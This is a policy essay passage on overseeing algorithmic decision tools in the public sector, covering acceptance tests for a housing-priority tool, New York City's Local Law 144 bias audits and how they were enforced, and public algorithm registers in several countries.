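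It is hardly realistic for the housing office to stop using its case-management software altogether, because the software holds every tenancy record and moving them would take months. The office instead needs a right to switch off the "suggested priority" column while keeping everything else, with no extra charge and no loss of support. The list would then return to the order the office used before March 2026. A supplier will accept this right more readily than a threat to cancel, and the office is more likely to use it.

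### An acceptance test for the housing tool

A right to refuse failing software is usable only if failure is defined, and the standard documents leave the definition to the buyer. The EU clauses require tests against thresholds set in advance, but the accuracy annex contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. In the paper by Johnson and colleagues, a privacy manager said her department could ask a supplier for a performance figure but could not tell whether the figure was good.

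Suppose the housing office requires that no more than 5% of applications be wrongly ranked low. Two officers read each file without seeing the software's number and agree on the most urgent fifth. A file counts as wrongly ranked low if the officers put it in that fifth and the software does not. In the earlier example of 200 files, the software passed over 12 urgent families, or 6% of the files, which is over the limit.

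The supplier then offers an improved version. The officers test it on 300 past applications drawn at random, and it wrongly ranks 9 of them (3%) low. The supplier says the software has passed.

But 300 files are only a sample, and another 300 would give a different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way of finding the range of true error rates that are consistent with a test result. For an observed rate p in n cases, the ends of the 95% interval are

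(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.03 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The true rate could be above or below 5%, so the test has not shown whether the software meets the limit. The contract has to state in advance whether such a result counts as a pass. The office should require the *upper* end of the interval to fall below 5%. Under that rule the supplier has not passed, but it can ask for a bigger test.

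| Files | Wrongly ranked low | Observed rate | 95% interval | Result | Most errors that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% | Limit not shown to be met | 7 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% | Pass | 36 |

Under this rule, good software will often fail a small test. Software with a true error rate of 3% would pass the 300-file test only about one time in three, but the 1,000-file test nearly nine times in ten. Software with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass either test less than 3% of the time. If the supplier can retake the test without limit, even that software will eventually pass by luck, so the contract should limit the number of attempts and require fresh files for each.

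If two officers each spend ten minutes on every file, a test of 300 files takes 100 hours and a test of 1,000 takes 333 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's work. The officers should also compare their lists before they agree on a final one. If two experienced officers disagree about more than 5% of the files, the limit may be stricter than the office's own judgement can support.

A 5% limit on errors can also allow the software to miss a quarter of the urgent families. The officers put 60 of the 300 files in the most urgent fifth, so 9 errors mean that the software overlooked 15% of the urgent families. An error rate of 5% would mean 15 missed families, or 25%. If the office meant to limit the share of urgent families that the software misses, all 300 test cases would have to be urgent, and the officers would need to read about 1,500 files to find them. The office must state in the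 contract which measure applies, because a supplier will naturally choose the one with the smaller number.

Software that passes overall can still fail for one group. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants wrote in a second language, and 10 of the 30 errors were in their files. Their error rate is 6.7%, against 2.4% for everybody else. If the office applied the 5% limit and the same rule to this group separately, the software could make at most 2 errors in the 150 files and still pass. The office would do better to add more second-language files to the sample, to judge that group fairly.

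### Do suppliers change their products?

Nobody seems to have measured whether purchasing conditions make AI products better, so most of the evidence is about how suppliers behave in negotiations, and it is mixed. One city's drone supplier admitted where its product worked badly, and the city rewrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more accounts of suppliers refusing to give basic information, change their contracts or reduce a risk. Three interviewees had failed to get accuracy figures broken down by group, which the housing office needs most.

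Refusing to buy worked best where city staff had the authority to block a purchase. One city required a review before any department could buy AI. When a supplier told the official in charge, whom the researchers call Rebecca, that the model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards. The researchers don't report whether Rebecca's supplier later changed its mind, but her refusal still protected the city's residents.

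Suppliers also shape the conditions that governments set for them. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), Will lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the revised draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that duties should follow the data rather than depend on who made the model, and GSA's final text narrowed the flow-down duties in that direction. Some of these changes may well have made the clause more workable. But even the US federal government had to bargain, and a city of 50,000 people has much less leverage.

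Environmental purchasing has a longer record. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014) compares Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings, with similar cities that had no such rule. In the cities with the rule, private developers also put up more LEED buildings, and more local building professionals gained LEED credentials. Simcoe and Toffel used several statistical methods to check that these cities were not simply greener to begin with. Their explanation is that public orders gave local firms a reason to learn the new methods, which they could then sell to private customers.

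Accessibility rules have a less encouraging record. Since 2001, US federal agencies have had to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers usually fill in a standard form describing how well their own products comply. In 2023, GSA's first government-wide assessment still found that agencies' technology fell well short of the requirements. LEED has an outside body check each building, whereas the accessibility form relies on the seller's own account, much like the FactSheets that suppliers filled with marketing. The two policies differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that outside checking made the difference, but it is a reason to fund testing before better forms.

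### Small cities, large suppliers and cheap tools

A small city has little power over a supplier and often has nobody who can run a test. Buying together helps with both problems. Besides its FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition publishes a Vendor Agreement that cities can attach to a contract. It requires the supplier to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the city the means to monitor and audit the product. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied intended to use only the parts that mattered most to them. That is understandable, but it gives up some of the advantage of acting together, because a supplier can more easily resist a clause that its other customers have dropped.

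Cities could also share the acceptance test. Five housing offices could each contribute 200 files, so that no office has to read all 1,000. The combined result would show whether the product works in general. Each city would then check a smaller local sample for signs that its applicants differ from the rest, for instance because far more of them write in a second language.

Conditions can also favour large suppliers, which already have lawyers and compliance staff. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA for a phased timetable and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens. A startup might well give up on public contracts if every city had a different annex. Paperwork is the main problem, since testing a product on the buyer's files requires little from the supplier beyond access. Buyers could ask small firms for fewer documents but hold every supplier to the same maximum error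 rate.

Certification would spread the cost further, with one outside body testing a product for all its customers. Some of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted this. A certifier would need a test set for each use, and whoever paid the certifier would have some influence over it. Large suppliers could afford certificates more easily than small ones, unless public buyers paid for the testing. I would let a certificate reduce local testing but not replace it.

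Contract terms have no effect on tools acquired without a contract, such as free accounts and purchases below a spending threshold. To address this, three of the seven cities created an AI review separate from purchasing, which can also cover free tools. When a product comes only with standard terms, reviewers can't change them, but they can still tell staff not to use the product for decisions about people.

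Public purchasing rules don't bind banks, landlords or private employers. Some companies borrow from them, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says the EU clauses are fast becoming a source of good practice for private contracts. But a company that borrows the clauses sets its own accuracy limits, and it will set them to protect its own interests. If an employer receives 2,000 applications for ten jobs and its software wrongly rejects 100 good candidates, the employer can still fill every post, so it has no business reason to pay for a larger test or insist on a lower error rate.

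City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they were tired of negotiating for basics, such as an honest account of how a supplier uses residents' data, and thought suppliers should have to provide them to sell at all. As a minimum, the law could require suppliers of software that ranks people for jobs, homes or loans to test it on realistic cases and give every buyer the results, including the number of cases and the worst result for any group. Cities could then set their own limits, because they answer to the people on the waiting list at elections. Where the organization using the software loses nothing by turning the wrong people away, lawmakers or a regulator would have to set the limits too.

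## Auditing systems and enforcing the duty

Employers are unlikely to write a stricter test into their contracts if they gain nothing from it, so some lawmakers have required audits instead. An *audit* is an examination of a system against a stated measure by someone other than its supplier or deployer. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Its Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Researchers have since studied what employers published, and the state has examined how the city enforced the law.

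### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools whose score or ranking dominates a decision about a job applicant or employee. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, states on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must give this notice ten business days before they use the tool.

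Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). A candidate who objects to the software can usually only look for work elsewhere.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. Candidates cannot sue under it. All the duties fall on employers, and Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that suppliers can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The city can regulate employers that hire there, but many suppliers are based elsewhere.

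No audit result violates Local Law 144. An employer could publish figures showing that its software shortlists men at twice the rate of women and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply. The drafters applied the consumer-choice idea to people who need a job, expecting them to read the results and avoid employers with biased tools. They also expected employers to choose fairer software for fear of losing applicants or facing a federal investigation.

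### The impact ratio

Auditors must report each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Local Law 144 doesn't apply to housing, but the waiting-list software can show how the calculation works. If the software shortlists 200 of the 500 applicants in one group and 90 of the 300 in another, their selection rates are 40% and 30%. The second group's impact ratio is then 30/40, or 0.75.

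US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for when to look further, and it does not settle whether anyone broke the law. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to shortlist 96 people from the second group, six more than it did.

The ratio alone does not show how likely it is that the gap arose by chance. With these numbers, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the groups were a tenth of the size, with 20 of 50 and 9 of 30 shortlisted, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time, and shortlisting one more person from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 0.83. For this reason, DCWP's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found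 that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups, so results for the groups with the fewest applicants go unreported.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no, as in the housing column. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone assessed. That can be a poor guide to who succeeds. Suppose that, of the 800 applicants, 255 from the first group (51%) and 145 from the second (48%) score above the median. The ratio of these shares is 0.95, which looks fine. But the city has only forty flats, which go to the top forty scorers. If 33 of them are from the first group (6.6% of that group) and 7 are from the second (2.3%), the ratio for getting a home is 0.35.

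An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the right people were shortlisted. If the second group contains more families in urgent need, selecting both groups at the same rate, for a ratio of 1, would still leave too many of those families waiting. The test that the housing office plans for January would reveal this, but Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to run a similar one.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

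In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the notices and audits as a job seeker would. Wright and colleagues assigned them 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

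Students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often stopped searching when time ran out. Less than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were, because employers had placed the reports among diversity statements, privacy notices and financial audits. The method could not detect notices that employers send only after someone applies, and a sample of graduate employers may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

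It would be natural to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, but the study doesn't show that, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
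- It has an audit and has chosen not to post it, to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some missing audit reports are violations and others are legal, but nobody outside the company can tell which. Researchers call this *null compliance*.

The missing figure is the number of employers that use covered tools. Depending on that number, the same 18 reports could mean nearly anything.

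| Share of the 391 employers using covered tools | Employers with a duty to publish | Share of those that published |
|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 5% |
| Half | about 196 | 9% |
| A tenth | about 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

The count of 18 may be too high, since one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. When the researchers asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, but nobody could check those answers.

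The published results probably also make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Employers may have been using fair software, but auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

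An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence against the employer. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give cases based on unequal outcomes a low priority, which makes a federal investigation less likely but doesn't stop rejected applicants from suing under discrimination law. A lawyer could reasonably advise the employer not to publish the audit. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it.

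### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of these audits in *Auditing the Audits*, which covers all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit.

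In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because that study counted individual ratios rather than audits. Its sample had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios in each, and nine low ratios scattered at random among them would leave about half of the reports with at least one. The two findings may therefore describe much the same tools.

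All the low ratios in the 2025 study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of them, the software selected a group of non-White applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing information makes even these figures uncertain. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked it for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If an auditor knows that s of the n applicants in a group were selected, and x other applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

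s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower end assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the software rejected them all, and the upper end assumes that it selected them all. If another 100 applicants in the housing example left the question blank, the second group's rate would be between 22.5% (90/400) and 47.5% (190/400). The first group's rate is 40%, so the second group's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19.

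Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the people who leave a question blank rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these people resembled the applicants who had answered, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in documents that some companies presented as showing their tools had no problems. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even where most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

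The rules also let auditors use invented data if an employer has too little of its own. About 16% of the reports relied on such test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group nearly equal results, whatever the real tool does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor can build test data in several ways, and that the choice can change the result drastically.

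Real data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the housing supplier sells its column to two cities. In the first, it shortlists 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. In the second, the figures are reversed. Each city has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the pooled data the software has shortlisted 60 of 200 people in each group, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of records from the hiring-test company pymetrics, concludes that when a supplier's tool serves many employers, auditors should test each position separately. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and some employers appeared to have posted identical results.

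It isn't always clear what the audit examined, either. A hiring system may combine one company's program for reading CVs with another's ranking software and a cut-off that the employer sets. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look harmless by itself while the combination filters out one group. The law requires an audit of "the tool" but doesn't specify which of these parts it means, or whether the recruiters' own choices count. For the housing office, an audit of the number alone could find a ratio of 0.95 even if officers then skipped every file with a handwritten letter.

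Audit results also go out of date. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a report for 2024, and some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the record. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of the job-matching service run by the city of Barcelona, found that the fairness of the system's results changed over time. A yearly audit can miss such changes, particularly if the supplier updates the model between audits.

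### How the city looked for violations

The state comptroller's office, which had already criticised New York City's list of its own algorithms, then audited DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit, published in December 2025, covers July 2023 to June 2025 and calls the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

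Because DCWP relied mainly on complaints, the comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring software. DCWP received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

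The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department's reviewers had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

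The 17 problems are possible violations, and some companies may have had more than one. But the 32 companies were on the list because Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had found audits the companies had published. The sample left out every employer that published nothing, so it probably contained the companies that were trying hardest to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were rare, to search for violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had identified.

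Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study. The firm profits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Its account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's, but DLA Piper also advises clients on the subject.

Since then, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has become the department's commissioner, taking over around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring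 tools. However, the new rules it describes as pending concern hidden fees and chatbots.

In late August 2026, DCWP's page on Local Law 144 still linked to the same rule, listed no enforcement action, and carried a note that the department "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023. The department now has more staff and a commissioner who wants to use them, but it has not visibly done so for this law.

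### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144 the auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or in the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that reports unfavourable results may not get next year's contract. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, criticised an early draft of the law for leaving open how employers would select auditors and who would vet them. It also notes that an auditor may hope to sell the client other services, and that one that stays for many years learns how the company works but may grow too close to it.

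Economists have tested what happens when companies do not choose or pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

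Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors under the new one reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants they audited then polluted less. Evidence on disclosure usually doesn't show whether better reporting leads to improvements like this.

The plants got most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Hiring software also differs from a chimney, where an inspector can measure the smoke with an instrument. The closest equivalent would be for DCWP to repeat the auditor's calculation from the employer's raw counts. That would be cheaper than measuring smoke, and it would expose the random-number audits immediately. It wouldn't catch an employer that had handed over only selected records, so inspectors would sometimes have to examine the hiring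 system itself.

A New York version could have employers pay a fee to the department, which would assign auditors at random from an approved list and recheck a few reports each month. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditing firms in their sample, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. With so few firms, an employer might well get the auditor it would have chosen anyway, but that auditor would no longer depend on the employer for its next contract.

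The EU's Digital Services Act takes a milder approach, requiring yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the Act forbids fees that depend on the result. It also bars firms that have sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months, and limits any one firm to ten consecutive years. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that these rules may not be enough, because a large accounting firm that also audits a company's finances has a reason to be lenient about its algorithms to protect the fees from the financial audit.

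Even a fully independent auditor can lack information. Auditors in New York told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed, often because the employer had hired them but the supplier held the data. The Barcelona audit also found that the city service lacked information about its shortlisting software that the supplier had. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of pymetrics in which the company helped to frame the questions. The auditors presumably saw more than an outsider could, but the company had some influence over what they looked for. With a legal right to the supplier's records, auditors would not have to accept such influence in exchange for access.

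### Published results, filed reports and searches

Almost everything known about Local Law 144 comes from reports that employers had to publish. Without them, Cornell's students would have had nothing to count and DCWP no list of companies to review. Many audit regimes make less information public. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors' reports don't always become public, which slows the development of common auditing standards.

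Publication also gives employers with bad results a reason to hide them, and a short summary leaves out most of what someone needs to check an audit. A regulator could demand the raw counts, the data for each position and the name of every supplier, while keeping trade secrets confidential. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish the audits in one place. Employers that had not filed could then no longer claim that applicants had overlooked the audit on their websites.

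Filing audits with a regulator isn't enough by itself. When DCWP reviewed the 32 companies, its staff had the audits and still missed nearly everything that the comptroller's staff noticed. The Digital Services Act requires both filing and publication. Platforms send the complete audit report to the European Commission and publish a version from which they may remove confidential information. If officials overlook a problem in the full report, outsiders may notice signs of it in the public version.

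Neither method fixes null compliance as long as employers decide for themselves whether the duty covers them. Wright and colleagues would base the duty on a tool's purpose and require an audit of any software that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect their decisions. But an employer known to use ranking software could not excuse a missing report by claiming the duty didn't apply.

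| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Weak audits, copied results, low ratios that employers disclose | Audits that employers keep back, tools that they consider exempt |
| Full reports filed with a regulator | Errors in the calculation, missing data, results for single positions | Anything, if nobody reads them; employers that don't file |
| Complaints | Missing notices, when a candidate knows about the tool | Tools that candidates don't know about, differences between groups |
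| Searches by the regulator | Unreported tools, hidden audits | Employers outside the sample |

Complaints work best when the person harmed can see the mistake, as people who received Robodebt letters could. A rejected job applicant sees only her own result, which cannot reveal an impact ratio of 0.6. She may not even know that the employer used software, especially if it broke the law by not notifying her. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, yet DCWP relied mainly on complaints to decide where to look.

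Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have searched more actively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller concluded the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses them in connection with the city's general consumer-protection law. The department itself blamed a lack of resources, not a lack of authority, so money was probably the bigger obstacle, and the department now has more of it.

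A small search would be enough. DCWP could pick 100 employers at random and ask each one which software scores or ranks its applicants, how much weight the scores carry and where its audit is. The sample would include about 50 employers using covered tools if half of the city's employers used them, and about 10 if a tenth did. A sample of 100 can easily tell those two cases apart, so it would supply the missing figure in the table of compliance rates. Some employers would give false answers, but the department could ask a few for a demonstration, as it has already agreed to do in other cases.

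Random checks would also give employers a stronger financial reason to publish. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that the city will catch it and impose the maximum fine for a full year. The expected cost is $5,475, which is small compared with the risk of giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer by publishing. At a 30% chance, the expected cost rises to $164,250, and publishing starts to look like the cautious choice.

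Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of publishing audit results. Wright and colleagues discuss a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect employers from liability over results they disclose. More employers would presumably publish bad ratios, but applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected would lose evidence that could win them compensation. A narrower rule might protect an employer for only a few months, and only if it corrected or dropped the tool in that time. Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, so that a bad audit would itself have consequences.

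Even without much enforcement, Local Law 144 has led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The recruiters who read applications instead may discriminate less or more than the software did, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

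## Publishing a register of systems

New York City has no central list of hiring audits, so researchers had to look for them on one employer's website after another. A *register*, a public list of the AI systems that an organisation or government uses, spares readers that search. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first ones in September 2020, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato's *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The housing office can take most of what a register entry needs from its internal inventory, but it also has to decide what to tell readers outside the office.

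### What an entry contains and who reads it

The United Kingdom has one of the more detailed templates, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body fills it in for each tool, and the government publishes the completed record in an online repository. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guide for officials who write the records, divides the template into two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a description of a few sentences, a web page and a contact address. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It covers who is accountable for the tool, which companies supplied which parts, how staff use the output, how people can appeal, what data went into the model, how well it performs and what could go wrong. Officials who already have the facts usually need three to five hours to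 write a record.

The guide includes a sample record for an invented council that allocates about 3,000 secondary-school places a year. It gives the job title of the person accountable, the name of the software company and the two-week deadline for parents to appeal. It also lists a proprietary machine-learning model that estimates each child's travel time. Staff check the software's allocations and can override them, and the council counts the overrides and the successful appeals. The record omits those counts, although a journalist would probably look for them first.

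Before the government wrote the standard, the research company BritainThinks asked members of the public what they wanted from it. Participants thought a central website was sensible, but few would have known to look there, and they expected journalists and researchers to read the records and raise any concerns. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* predicted at most a slight gain in public understanding and trust, and suggested that signs, letters or local announcements would reach more people. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society organisations can read the records and pass on what they learn. The British register therefore depends on intermediaries, although its first tier is meant for everyone.

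### Which bodies report

The British standard was voluntary for its first two years. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024 and began the roll-out that March. The repository held 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Public bodies had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months, so about two and a half years of mostly voluntary reporting had produced only six. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the repository held 125 records by April 2026 and that departments had met a target of publishing records for all their known tools by the end of 2025. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so a department that had overlooked a tool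 could still meet it.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to central departments and those government agencies that deal with the public. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect people, or if it interacts directly with the public. The policy's examples include a score that determines someone's priority for a public service and a tool that summarises people's submissions for officials. The housing column provides both a score and a summary. The British policy would still require a record if the office hid the score and kept the summary, though that change might take the tool outside Colorado's law.

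But reporting is voluntary for local government. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Computer Weekly that nine local authorities had opted in. Camden council in London, for example, has published a record for RentSense, a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind with their rent.

The British mandate is also a government policy rather than a law, and it sets no penalty for a missing record. The government relies mainly on spending controls to secure compliance. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that, since early 2025, these controls have required departments' digital projects to comply with the standard. They would not cover a feature like the housing column, which arrived in an update at no extra cost.

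It is unclear whether the records have increased public trust. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of their effect on trust as completed in March 2026, but does not appear to have published the result. It describes the method as an analysis of published records. Officials can tell from the records whether they are clear and complete, but to find out whether they affect trust, officials would have to ask people who had read them.

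The Dutch government runs a much larger register, in which registration is voluntary. It grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that summer. In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority that also coordinates the supervision of algorithms, called for registration to become compulsory for government organisations. According to its *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), more than half of the municipalities and more than three quarters of the independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment.

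Parliament had already asked the government to consider a legal duty to register systems. In September 2025 State Secretary Van Marum of the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) replied that the time for one had not (yet) come. Departments had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Van Marum planned to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent auditor could check compliance with, and had asked the government's audit service to test the register's entries for quality and completeness.

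The audit could find tools that an agency has overlooked, which a legal duty can't do by itself. But a duty would make an empty page harder to excuse, since a municipality could no longer say that registration was optional. The Dutch register has kept growing in the meantime. Das and Guha (2026) worked with 1,507 Dutch entries in mid-2026 for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Parliamentary pressure can evidently produce entries too, though perhaps mainly from bodies that were already willing.

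Canada released its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that it listed 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Germany has no federal register. Peljto and colleagues describe at least five federal and state platforms that publish some information about AI, and the same application sometimes appears on several of them under different names.

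| Country | Who reports | Entries | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Central departments and agencies that deal with the public | 125 (April 2026) | Reporting is voluntary for councils and police |
| Netherlands | Public bodies, with no legal duty | 1,507 (mid-2026) | In 2025, over half of municipalities had registered nothing |
| Canada | Federal departments and agencies | 409 (first release) | Fewer than a quarter of federal bodies appear |
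| United States | Federal agencies | 3,611 (mid-2026) | Many empty fields |
| Germany | No federal register | Several separate platforms | Duplicates and differing descriptions |

### Missing fields and empty ones

An entry can lack information because the template has no field for it or because nobody filled in the field. Das and Guha measured both. They collected 8,368 records from 17 registers and similar lists covering 72 countries, and matched them to 23 common fields. Every list included the system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 included a description. Only two had a field for risks, two for the legal basis and two for outside evaluation. They found a field for appeals in only one, the US federal inventory.

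Das and Guha's count for the British template looks too low. They leave out its fields for appeals and risks, perhaps because they worked from a shorter version of the data. Even so, most registers offer little help to a reader who wants to challenge a decision, and the American field for appeals is often empty.

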